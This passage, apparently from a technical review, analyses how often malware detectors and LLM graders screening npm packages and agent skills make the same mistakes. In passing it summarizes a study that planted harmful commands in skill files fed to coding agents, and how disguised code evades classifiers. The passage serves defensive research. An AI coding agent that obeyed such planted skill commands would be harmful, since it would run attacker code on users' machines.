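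The regression corrects the bias without modelling correlation. The share of a model's feedback that a grader accepts depends on how much of it is valid and on how often that grader accepts valid and invalid items. Jain and colleagues fitted these quantities to all 196 pairs of writer and grader, using human labels to anchor them. With no labelled sets, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one, it matched that of the four-objection rule, which also needed labels to choose its threshold. Labelling five of the six sets took about 200 person-hours. A registry could use such a regression to estimate how many uploads in a batch are harmful, but not to decide which ones to block.

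### When a shared error looks like the truth

Harm is probably not the main reason detectors agree at a registry, though methods that use no labels assume it is. In the running example, with one harmful upload in 1,000 and an error correlation of 0.4, shared false positives contribute about ten times as much as harm does to the covariance between the detectors' verdicts. CARE would probably mistake "looks suspicious" for the harm factor, and the Dawid–Skene method could make a similar mistake.

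Comparing models of dependence may not settle this either. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that different models gave substantially different error rates. With ten or fewer tests, researchers could rarely tell from the data which model was right, and few registries run more than ten detectors.

Supporters of weighting mostly accept that some labels are necessary. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items if quality might not be the strongest common factor. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to start the Dawid–Skene procedure for two LLM classifiers. This is sensible, but with only two classifiers, the final estimates still depend partly on the starting point. Ameur and colleagues recommend human review of a random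 sample by default. In their simulations, as three graders' errors became more dependent on each other, the error in the label-free estimate of an agent's success rate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When people checked a random 10% of cases, the error stayed below 1 point.

### How many labels joint errors need

A registry can measure joint false positives with little manual review. Estimating the example's correlation of 0.4 to within 0.1 either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 8,200 harmless items, even if the registry already knows each detector's own error rate. Because almost all uploads are harmless, the registry could run both detectors on about 8,200 uploads and have people check only the 74 or so that both flag.

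Measuring how often both detectors miss the same harmful item takes much more data, about 2,100 harmful items for the same precision. PyPI was removing about 20 malicious packages a week when Vu and colleagues interviewed its administrators, so collecting that many would take about two years. The collection would also leave out any harmful packages that everyone had missed. In the example, fewer than five harmful uploads are among the nearly 97,000 that both detectors passed. A reviewer who sampled those at random would find about one for every 21,000 checked, which would take about 350 hours at a minute each.

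A supporter of weighting can reply that false positives matter most when a registry is deciding whether to block automatically. By the limits given earlier, the agreement rule makes between 80 and 90 catches however correlated the detectors' misses are. This reply is weaker for a large panel, where the registry needs to know about many pairs and about errors that three or more detectors share.

### Weights that go out of date

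Weights also become wrong when uploads change. Montaruli and colleagues' classifier initially caught 95% of malicious packages, and a pass from it divided the odds of harm by about 20. After they disguised the packages, it caught only 24%, and a pass divided the odds by only 1.3. A registry that kept the old weight would go on clearing packages even though a pass was now little evidence that they were safe.

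LLM graders have a similar problem even without an attacker. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which one grader recognised 84% of successful agent runs among the shortest third but only 18% among the longest third. They simulated four agents whose runs differed in such ways and corrected the grader's results with a single pair of error rates. The correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Estimating separate rates for 48 kinds of run required many labels, as 600 gave adequate coverage of only 21% of the cases and 4,800 gave adequate coverage of 81%.

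Their remedy is to keep auditing, with a known chance of human review for every item. The estimated rate of harm then stays unbiased even when the model of the graders is wrong. That chance can vary by verdict. A registry with PyPI's 20,000 weekly releases could review everything that both detectors flag and a random 1% of the rest, which would take about six hours a week if the example's error rates held. This would keep the weights on alarms reasonably current. But it would find only about one harmful package every two years among those both detectors had passed, so the weights on passes could be badly out of date before anyone noticed.

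## Do package detectors make the same mistakes?

To choose a rule or set weights, a registry needs to know how often its detectors err on the same packages. For npm, the best evidence is the benchmark that earlier sections used for GuardDog's error rates. The benchmark study has two versions. *Understanding NPM Malicious Package Detection* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight detectors in 13 variants. The other version, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, covers 11 and includes IntelGuard, built by a team with the same lead author.

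### The benchmark

The researchers gathered 9,551 malicious package versions. About half came from published datasets and half from npm mirrors, which still held copies of packages that npm had deleted. Removing duplicates and 1,502 empty placeholders left the 7,787 that went to the expert review described earlier. A package kept its malicious label only if at least two of the three experts agreed, which left 6,420. For the harmless set, the researchers took the latest versions of 7,288 heavily downloaded packages and checked that two security databases listed none of them as malicious.

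| Detector | Method | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Lists sensitive functions in the code | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, trace mode | Runs the package and watches it | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| GuardDog | Rules that follow data through the code | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| MalPacDetector (SVM) | Classifier trained on 24 yes-or-no features | 88.4% | 1.6% |
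| SAP (random forest) | Classifier trained on 140 statistical features | 66.3% | 0.1% |
| GENIE | Strict queries about data flow | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | LLM grader | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Malicious and harmless packages call the same functions to read files, open connections and run commands, so the detectors differ mainly in how much further evidence they need. Packj's static mode needs almost none, flagging any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions. GENIE's query for data theft requires at least three kinds of system data flowing to the same web destination, so it misses packages that steal only one or two kinds. GuardDog looks for a path from sensitive data to the network and ignores known legitimate installation scripts.

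The recall for MalPacDetector in this table differs from the 73.8% that Guo and colleagues published, because their row fits the 7,787 packages from before the experts' review. They also report that MalPacDetector and Packj's static mode both flagged 87.3% of the malware, which is impossible if MalPacDetector caught only 73.8%. Its results in combination with GuardDog imply 88.4%. If that is right, nearly two-thirds of its apparent misses in the published row were packages that the experts had judged not to be malicious, and the labelling problem described earlier would have lowered its published recall by almost 15 points.

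### The published combinations

Guo and colleagues paired the detectors under both rules and ranked the pairs by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. These are some of the best pairs from the eight-detector version, with GuardDog alone for comparison:

| Rule | Detectors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | GuardDog alone | 97.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Any alarm | GuardDog, SocketAI | 96.5% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
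| Any alarm | SocketAI, MalPacDetector | 97.4% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| Any alarm | GuardDog, MalPacDetector | 96.9% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Agreement | GuardDog, Packj static | 97.4% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| Agreement | Packj static, MalPacDetector | 98.2% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Agreement | GuardDog, MalPacDetector | 98.1% | 85.1% | 91.2% |

The any-alarm rule does well here, partly because almost half the packages are malicious. The best agreement pair scores below IntelGuard alone and slightly below GuardDog alone. The researchers still recommend it for automated build pipelines that need few false alarms. For systems where a miss would do serious harm, they recommend acting on an alarm from either GuardDog or SocketAI.

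### Recovering the shared errors

The joint errors below are calculated from these published rates. Under the any-alarm rule, GuardDog and SocketAI together caught 95.14% of the 6,420 malicious packages, so both missed about 312. The pair's precision implies that, between them, the two flagged about 225 different harmless packages. GuardDog flagged 179 and SocketAI about 52, a total of 231, so both must have flagged about six of the same packages.

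The published percentages are rounded to two decimal places, so a count of shared errors could be off by about one. That is negligible for the 312 misses, but the six false positives could be five or seven. Another sample of harmless packages could easily produce half or twice as many false positives.

| Pair | Shared false positives | Expected if independent | Shared misses | Expected if independent |
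|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog, MalPacDetector | 104 | 3 | 438 | 75 |
| GuardDog, IntelGuard | 29 | under 3 | 166 | 40 |
| GuardDog, SocketAI | 6 | 1 | 312 | 360 |
| SocketAI, MalPacDetector | 6 | 1 | 409 | 415 |
| GuardDog, Packj static | 153 | 153 | 29 | 8 |

GuardDog and MalPacDetector make largely the same mistakes. Of the 117 harmless packages that MalPacDetector flags, GuardDog also flags 104. The error correlation is about 0.7 among harmless packages and 0.6 among malicious ones, well above the 0.4 in the running example. GuardDog uses hand-written rules and MalPacDetector is a trained classifier, but a registry that combined them for that reason would gain less than it expected.

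GuardDog and IntelGuard overlap less, with correlations of roughly 0.2 for false positives and 0.3 for misses. But because both detectors rarely flag harmless packages, even a correlation of 0.2 means they share about ten times as many false positives as expected if their errors were independent. IntelGuard and MalPacDetector also share about 177 misses, compared with the 46 expected if their errors were independent.

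SocketAI is the best complement to GuardDog. It catches a slightly larger share of the packages that GuardDog misses than of the rest. The correlation between their misses is only about −0.05, so most of the benefit comes from the misses being close to independent, which is unusual in this table.

GuardDog and OSSGadget are both rule sets that read code without running it. GuardDog missed 647 of the malicious packages and OSSGadget missed 542, but only 68 were missed by both, compared with the 55 expected if their misses were independent. The two rule sets share far fewer misses than GuardDog shares with a trained classifier. Guo and colleagues similarly call diversity of method a proxy for complementarity, not its cause.

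### Independent errors that don't help

Packj's static mode produces false positives almost independently of GuardDog's, but it is nearly useless for confirming GuardDog's alarms. It flags 86% of harmless packages, so it also flags about 86% of those GuardDog wrongly flags. Requiring both tools to flag a package removes only about 26 of GuardDog's 179 false positives and loses 55 of the malicious packages GuardDog catches.

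Guo and colleagues credit the pairing of GuardDog and Packj with filtering out each detector's independent false positives. It does filter out Packj's, which number more than 6,000, but a registry could avoid those by running GuardDog alone. Compared with GuardDog alone, requiring both detectors to agree raises precision only from 97.0% to 97.4%.

MalPacDetector removes about 75 of GuardDog's false positives, even though the two detectors' errors are strongly correlated. SocketAI removes about 173, but it also fails to confirm more than half of GuardDog's correct alarms, so that pair catches only 39% of the malware.

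### Why some pairs overlap

The clearest case of a shared cause is a pair of SAP classifiers, a decision tree and a random forest that use the same 140 features. Of those features, 65% just count files of different types. The random forest caught about 41 more malicious packages than the decision tree and missed at most one or two that the decision tree caught, so a registry that ran both would gain almost nothing from the decision tree.

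That last figure comes from a statistic in the study, McNemar's chi-squared. If b is the number of packages that only the first detector gets wrong and c the number that only the second gets wrong, it is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic is 39 for the SAP pair. Together with the difference of 41 catches, this means that the two detectors disagreed on only a little over 40 of the 13,708 packages. The statistic tests whether two detectors have different error rates, but Guo and colleagues use it to measure complementarity. Two equally accurate detectors that never erred on the same package would score zero, although they would complement each other perfectly. GuardDog scores 4,020 with Packj's static mode and 1,920 with SocketAI, mainly because Packj makes so many more errors. A registry should use the joint error counts to measure complementarity instead.

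A second classifier can catch packages that the first misses even when they share features. Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, trained three classifiers in different ways on largely the same features. One learned only from harmless packages and looked for outliers. Another, a decision tree, flagged 78 of the 95 malicious packages that the whole system found in a week of npm uploads. The other two classifiers and a search for copies found the remaining 17.

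Detectors can also make the same mistake because they share a rule. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless Python package, gen_wrappers, which fetches an image from a server on the user's own machine and converts it to text. GuardDog, OSSGadget and Bandit4Mal all flagged it, mainly because each treats suspicious-looking links as a sign of malware. A majority vote among the three would therefore have wrongly flagged it too.

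GuardDog may overlap with MalPacDetector for a similar reason. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules, which check for installation scripts and suspicious links, produce more than 90% of its detections. MalPacDetector's 24 features describe security-related behaviour in the code, and some may detect the same signs. The published results do not identify the shared packages, so this is only a guess.

Detectors miss the same packages when an attacker's trick works against their whole class. When attackers disguised text strings in their code, both SAP classifiers and Cerebro, another trained classifier, caught only about 26% of the packages. Two detectors that each miss 74% of the packages must both miss at least 48% of them. Packj's static mode still caught 86%, because renaming variables does not change which functions a package calls. Some attacks are outside what any of the detectors examine. For example,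 code that injects content into web pages runs in a browser, but all the tested detectors look for attacks on the machine that installs the package.

### Two detectors on the same language model

Detectors that use the same language model can make different mistakes. SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but SocketAI caught 44% of the malware and IntelGuard about 94%, a difference of about 49 points. IntelGuard must therefore have caught at least about 3,170 of the 3,569 packages that SocketAI missed.

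SocketAI has the model write several reports on each file, criticise them, and produce a final report with a score. IntelGuard extracts the code that leads to each sensitive function call. It then searches a collection of known malware, drawn from security companies' reports, and gives the model the most similar examples with experts' explanations of why they were harmful. It flags a package if the model classifies any extract as malicious.

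The retrieved examples probably account for little of the 49-point difference. In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,028 malicious npm packages. IntelGuard missed 24, a language model without the examples missed 44, and SocketAI missed about 580. The test without examples used GPT-4o models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval exactly, but a language model can clearly do much better than SocketAI without retrieved malware.

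SocketAI's workflow is a more likely cause. Guo and colleagues found that its critical stage, which tells the model to challenge earlier findings, often downgraded correct ones. The model also tended to score real malware below the 0.5 cutoff, and a limit of 20 files per package left some malicious code unread. These problems could make SocketAI miss packages for reasons unrelated to GuardDog's rules, which would fit the finding that the two tools' misses are nearly independent. If so, SocketAI, the best complement in the table, owes some of its independence to faults its developers would want to fix.

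SocketAI performed far better in its developers' tests. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught 96% of malicious packages with GPT-4 and 98% with GPT-3.5. The sample favoured smaller packages, so a limit on files would have mattered less. The re-implementation also caught 87% of malicious Python packages in the tests by Guo, Song and colleagues, so a weak model cannot fully explain its npm result.

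In Zahan and colleagues' study, two models used in the same workflow also shared errors. GPT-3.5 missed 52 of 2,180 malicious packages and GPT-4 missed about 90. Both models caught 2,057, so both missed about 20, compared with two if their errors were independent, a correlation of about 0.27. Compared with using GPT-4 alone, flagging a package whenever either model did would still have cut misses by more than three-quarters, but it would have raised false alarms from three to at least 195.

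Retrieval matters much more when attackers disguise their code. Among 1,041 disguised malicious Python packages, IntelGuard missed 28, while GPT-4o mini without retrieved examples missed 880. The larger GPT-4o instead flagged 62% of the disguised harmless packages, so two models from one company can make opposite mistakes on the same kind of code.

### Added catches minus added false alarms

Guo and colleagues propose that the value of a combination depends on how many catches the second detector adds minus how many false alarms it introduces. If value means accuracy on their benchmark, this must be true under the any-alarm rule, because each extra catch turns a wrong verdict into a right one and each extra false alarm does the reverse. SocketAI adds 335 catches and 46 false alarms to GuardDog's, and the net gain of 289 correct verdicts in 13,708 accounts for the whole rise in accuracy from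 93.97% to 96.08%.

The principle correctly rules out Packj's static mode as a partner for GuardDog under the any-alarm rule. According to the study's text, Packj catches 665 more malicious packages and adds 6,015 false alarms, but GuardDog missed only 647 packages, so 665 cannot be right. The tables imply 618 more catches and about 6,081 more false alarms. Either way, the pair's precision falls to about 50%.

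In a registry, harmless uploads are so much more common that the same subtraction gives a different answer. These are the effects of adding each detector to GuardDog in the earlier example of 100,000 uploads, 100 of them harmful, if the benchmark's error rates hold:

| Detector added under the any-alarm rule | Extra catches | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalPacDetector | 3.3 | 180 | 55 |
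| SocketAI | 5.2 | 630 | 120 |
| Packj static | 9.6 | 83,000 | 8,700 |

Every option now adds more false alarms than catches, so a registry that counted them equally would never add a second detector. SocketAI was the better partner for GuardDog on the benchmark, but MalPacDetector now adds less than half as many false alarms per extra catch as SocketAI does. It adds fewer because it repeats so many of GuardDog's false positives, and under the any-alarm rule a repeated false positive does not add a new false alarm. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, MalPacDetector is worth adding and SocketAI is not.

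### How far the counts carry over

The benchmark may overstate or understate false positives because Guo and colleagues chose popular packages as a hard test. Vu and colleagues found that rule-based scanners flagged popular Python packages more often than random ones, since popular packages tend to have more files and code. But Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages* that popular packages can be easier to recognise as harmless because they are better engineered. Their classifier flagged three of 5,193 popular packages and none of 397 ordinary ones, too few false positives to settle the question. The direction probably depends on the detector, so the false positives shared by a rule set and a classifier could change with package popularity in ways that neither detector's error rate would show.

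The malware sample is also biased towards some detectors. Datadog, which makes GuardDog, was the source of 935 versions and had identified them with its own detection rules, so GuardDog's recall on undiscovered malware may be below 90%. Attackers also often publish the same malicious code under many names. The 6,420 versions belong to 4,286 packages, many of which share a payload. If two detectors both miss a shared payload, the benchmark may count dozens of shared misses from a single cause.

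Four-fifths of the malicious packages used no evasion technique. Attackers might use evasion more often if npm screened every upload before publication, and the overlap between detectors' mistakes would then change. In tests on Python code, disguising the code lowered the recall of one trained classifier from 90% to 72% and that of another from 79% to 47%, while GuardDog's fell only from 82% to 79%. If attackers used more evasion, trained classifiers would probably share many more misses than they do now.

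Even without deliberate evasion, detectors' error rates changed over time. The SAP decision tree caught 87% of the 2021 malware but only 39% of the 2023 malware, because newer malicious packages were shorter and looked more like ordinary code. Cerebro's detection rate fell from 77% in 2022 to 27% in 2024–25. The benchmark's shared error rates are averages over these years, so a registry would need to measure them again on recent uploads.

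### Precision at a realistic base rate

Large scans of new uploads suggest that roughly one or two in a thousand are malicious. Sejfia and Schäfer found 95 malicious packages among 96,287 uploads to npm in one week of 2021, or 0.1%. *MalGuard* (2025) reports 113 among 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks, or 0.18%. Montaruli and colleagues ran a classifier on 91,949 releases. At the strict setting recommended for PyPI, it caught about 2.5 malicious releases a day for 37 days, or 0.1% of all the releases. Including those it missed, the known total was 216, or 0.23%. These are minimum figures because they exclude malware that every detector and reviewer missed.

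Suppose a registry with a base rate of 0.1% blocks only what both GuardDog and MalPacDetector flag. In 100,000 uploads:

| | Harmful uploads caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog alone | 90 | 2,450 | 3.5% |
| Both, if their errors were independent | 79 | 39 | 67% |
| Both, with the shared errors in the benchmark | 85 | 1,430 | 5.6% |

On the benchmark, the pair's precision is 98%. In the registry, two in three blocked packages would be malicious if the detectors' errors were independent, but with the measured overlap, only about one in 18 would be. With the same overlap, one in nine would be malicious if 0.2% of packages in the registry were malicious.

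Requiring both GuardDog and SocketAI to flag a package would be far more precise, at about 32%, with roughly 80 false alarms. But it would catch only 39 of the 100 harmful uploads, and its precision depends on those six shared false positives.

Detectors' precision varies widely in live scanning. Cerebro's was 99% on the npm benchmark, but *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) reports that when its developers ran it on new npm uploads, only 799 of its 2,230 alarms (36%) were correct. MalGuard did much better on PyPI, where 113 of its 144 alarms (78%) were correct. Used alone, it had a false positive rate of about 0.05%, much lower than GuardDog's on the npm benchmark. Of MalGuard's 31 false alarms, 25 were test uploads that used suspicious functions but did no harm. A second detector that looked for the same functions would probably have flagged many of them too.

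## Do LLM graders from different companies make different mistakes?

On npm, two detectors built on the same language model made very different mistakes. A registry could also have models from several companies judge the same uploads. Their mistakes differ, but overlap far more than they would if the models erred independently. The best measurements of this overlap come from models judging sentences and labelling products, so the effective-vote figures may not apply to code. Four studies have used several language models to assess skills or code, but none published how often the models were wrong on the same item.

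In a study that Kohli cites, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

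The 60% figure does not apply directly to screening, because two graders that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong about a skill. A registry needs to know how often they are wrong about the same skills, which error correlation measures.

### Correlation within and between companies

Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models from seven companies to check product data for Amazon. Each model judged whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its colour, contradicted it or left it open. Every model answered under three prompts, which made 21 graders for 12,726 products.

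| Pair of graders | Task | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different prompts | Products | 0.53 |
| Two models from one company | Sentences | 0.44 |
| Models from different companies | Sentences | 0.39 |
| Models from different companies | Products | 0.34 |

The gap between 0.44 and 0.39 is in the expected direction, but it is small and based on only two same-company pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. When Kohli's panel instead chose the better of two chatbot answers, the gap was 0.11.

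Individual pairs vary much more than that. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16. A registry that picked two graders just because they came from different companies could end up with either kind of pair. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44.

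Kohli also changed the prompt for the whole panel at once. With new wording and a different order of labels, the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items that all nine graders got wrong, 36 were in the third of the items on which annotators disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

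### Does a panel beat its best member?

Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on one dataset and lost to it on the other three:

| Dataset | Panel | Best single grader | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

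Stable ways of reweighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the first and last columns. A registry could use the best grader alone, but it would need labelled uploads to identify it. The best grader was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench.

The product panel did much better. Its majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best member, even though its 21 graders amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's nine graders did.

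| | Sentences (MNLI) | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Average member's error rate | 32.5% | 12.0% |
| Best member's error rate | 28.2% | 7.9% |
| Panel's error rate | 28.0% | 4.8% |

Majority voting removed 60% of the average grader's errors on products but only 14% on sentences, even though the average correlation between pairs of graders was nearly the same. The results can differ this much because a majority vote depends on how many graders err on the same item, which the average pairwise correlation does not determine.

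The effective-vote formula can give the same answer for two panels whose majority votes have different error rates. Suppose every grader in a very large panel errs on 10% of items and every pair of graders has an error correlation of 0.36. The errors could all fall on the 24% of items that are moderately hard, where each grader has a 42% chance of being wrong. Most graders are then right about every item, so the majority never errs. The same error rate and correlation could also arise if 80% of the graders are wrong on each of 6% of items and about 5% are wrong on each of the rest. The majority is then wrong on 6% of items.

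So the product panel's errors were probably more scattered. Its advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because Scarinci and colleagues used the panel's own votes to help set the reference labels. They generated the product descriptions with a language model, giving each product an intended label. If the panel's majority matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, they accepted the label without review. An expert later checked 400 of these accepted labels and rejected 12, and the researchers estimate from this that about 2.1% of all the labels are wrong.

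In each of those cases, the panel got credit for a wrong answer. Removing that credit lowers its accuracy to about 93.1%. The best member's true accuracy could be anywhere from 90.0% to 94.2%, depending on how often it agreed with the panel on those items, so the panel might not have beaten it. A second expert rejected only five of the 400, which would leave the panel at least a percentage point ahead. The same labels also mark as correct some errors that most of the graders shared, so the true correlation is probably above 0.36.

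### How far to trust a unanimous panel

Kohli's nine graders gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right about 99.98% of the time. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong answers. If there had been only two possible answers, those would also have been unanimous mistakes, and unanimous answers would have been right about 85% of the time.

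Unanimous agreement was more reliable on products. All 21 graders agreed on 36% of them, and neither expert found a mistake in the 100 unanimous cases they checked. This result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

How often a model repeats an answer can be a poor guide to whether that answer is correct. In a 2026 experiment, researchers collected 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems, in batches of 50 answers to the same question. Agreement among the answers predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was most predictive for mid-tier models that still got many questions wrong. On the science questions, the most consistent frontier model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Models from different providers also made some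 of the same confident mistakes.

Agreement between graders can still help a registry decide what people should review first. In Kohli's data, about 90% of the panel's wrong verdicts were on items where the graders disagreed, although those items made up two-thirds of the test.

### A jury of three models for agent skills

Most of the wrong verdicts on agent skills may be unanimous. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a three-stage screening system. Static rules come first. Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 then answers four narrow questions about each suspicious skill, such as whether it needs the permissions it requests. Skills that still look risky go to a jury of three models from other companies: GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

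If the jurors all agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again. The system then labels the skill malicious if two jurors vote "malicious". If only two vote "safe", it still treats the skill as malicious and sends it to a person. After the debate, a single juror can therefore stop a skill, as under the any-alarm rule.

Hou and Yang tested the system on 390 labelled skills, 55 of them malicious. The counts for the plain majority follow from their published results:

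| Stage or rule | Malicious skills caught (of 55) | Harmless skills flagged (of 335) |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 55 | 106 |
| Rules and Kimi | 55 | 28 |
| Rules, Kimi and a plain majority of the jury | 51 | 2 |
| Rules, Kimi and the jury's actual rule | 52 | 5 |

The tie rule caught one more malicious skill, a web scraper that hid its methods for avoiding bot detection, but also raised three more false alarms. That is a good trade-off for a registry with someone to review the held skills.

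Hou and Yang do not give error rates for the individual jurors or say how often jurors erred together, but some of this can be worked out. Four skills were still contested after the debate, one malicious and three harmless. A single vote for "malicious" stopped a skill, so the three harmless ones were false positives. The other two false positives must have been unanimous, as must the three misses, so five of the jury's 79 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Only one of the six mistakes under a plain majority vote was on a contested skill, so having people review only the contested skills would leave the other five uncorrected.

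The jurors disagreed on only seven of the 83 skills in the first round. If their errors had been independent, so few disagreements would imply that all three were wrong together on fewer than one skill, but they were all wrong on at least two, and possibly five. One likely reason is that each juror sees the evidence from the earlier stages along with the skill. These counts are small, but they come from the task that matters to a registry and suggest that models from three companies can make the same mistake about a skill.

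However, the jury cleared 23 of the 28 harmless skills that Kimi had flagged. About a third of Kimi's false positives were cryptocurrency skills whose handling of private keys looked suspicious when Kimi considered one question at a time. The jury judged each skill as a whole, so the change of question may have helped as much as the change of company.

At these error rates, if one upload in a thousand were harmful, the jury would raise about 1,260 fewer false alarms for each additional harmful skill it missed. About 6% of the skills it flagged would be harmful. The real share could be higher, because the labelled harmless skills seem harder to classify than usual. The static rules flagged 32% of them but only 14% of all skills on ClawHub.

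### Graders with different standards

A panel's members may also differ in how readily they flag anything, and a vote can then hide more than it corrects. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, ran four graders separately on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills:

| Grader | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-7B | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35% |

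They recommend combining several graders to reduce the bias of any one model, but they did not test a combination or report how often the graders were wrong about the same skills. If the rates are shares of the 78 malicious skills, a rule requiring three of the four graders to agree would catch at most 78% of them, far fewer than Qwen2.5-32B alone. Any three graders include at least one of the two weakest, which caught 43% and 35%, so the rule cannot catch more than the sum of those shares.

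The rates may not refer to malicious skills alone. If they cover all 100 skills, Qwen2.5-32B must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones. The published false positive figures also conflict. The main result is that an LLM grader caught all 78 malicious skills and cleared all 22 harmless ones, but the paper also gives the grader's precision as 96%, which would mean about three false positives.

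Model size may matter more than the company here. On the project's public leaderboard, Qwen2.5-32B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B each flagged 79% of the skills they assessed, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B flagged 31%. The models assessed different numbers of skills, so part of the difference in flag rates could come from the skills.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) combined the judgments of three small models in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They planted harmful commands in 2,826 skill files and gave the files to two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. The three models then read the logs of 5,629 runs and judged whether the agent had committed to running the command. This differs from screening because every skill was malicious and the models assessed the agent's response.

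| Share of runs flagged | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Estimate from human labels | 95.5% | 70.9% |

The majority vote comes very close to the human estimate. One of the researchers labelled 220 runs on which the graders had disagreed, without seeing their votes, and the majority was right on 93.6% of them. The graders were wrong on one of the 20 runs on which they all agreed. Yang and colleagues do not report how often each grader was wrong against these labels, or how often graders were wrong together.

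On Qwen Code's runs, Llama flagged nearly everything and Mistral flagged little. Their votes were opposite in at least 72% of the runs, so Gemma's verdict determined the result. The panel worked because Gemma, the grader in the middle, happened to be good, and the same vote would have given poor results with a poor grader in that position.

The three graders seem to have ranked Qwen Code's runs similarly but used very different thresholds for flagging them. Yang and colleagues describe the graders' agreement as no better than chance, because Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was −0.06. But the published figures imply that all three agreed on about 26% of the runs. Unrelated votes at the same flag rates would have produced agreement on about 16%, and the maximum possible at those rates is 28%.

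When GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable grader, settled the disputed Qwen Code runs, it matched the human labels less well than the majority vote did, with a kappa of 0.59 compared with 0.85. It tended to judge what eventually happened when it was supposed to judge what the agent had said it would do.

### Mixing companies or retraining one model

In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of building a panel, stacking and boosting. They trained five code models from four developers to recognise functions with security holes. Stacking trains a further model to combine the five models' verdicts. Boosting trains a single model several times, each time giving more weight to the examples the previous version got wrong.

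They tested both on Devign, where almost half of the 27,318 functions are vulnerable, and on ReVeal, where about 10% of the 22,734 functions are. They used a tenth of each dataset for testing.

| | Devign: missed | Devign: precision | ReVeal: missed | ReVeal: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 alone | 34% | 57% | 69% | 40% |
| Five models, stacking | 30% | 58% | 73% | 42% |
| Five models, choosing by the code | 30% | 57% | 68% | 43% |
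| StarCoder2, boosted | 29% | 59% | 57% | 38% |

Stacking helped on the balanced dataset, but on ReVeal it missed more holes than StarCoder2 alone. Sun and colleagues' variant of stacking, which chooses which model to rely on based on the code, missed slightly fewer holes there than StarCoder2 alone. Boosting one developer's model reduced misses the most on both datasets. On ReVeal, it did so partly by flagging more functions, including about 8% of the sound ones, compared with 5% for StarCoder2 alone.

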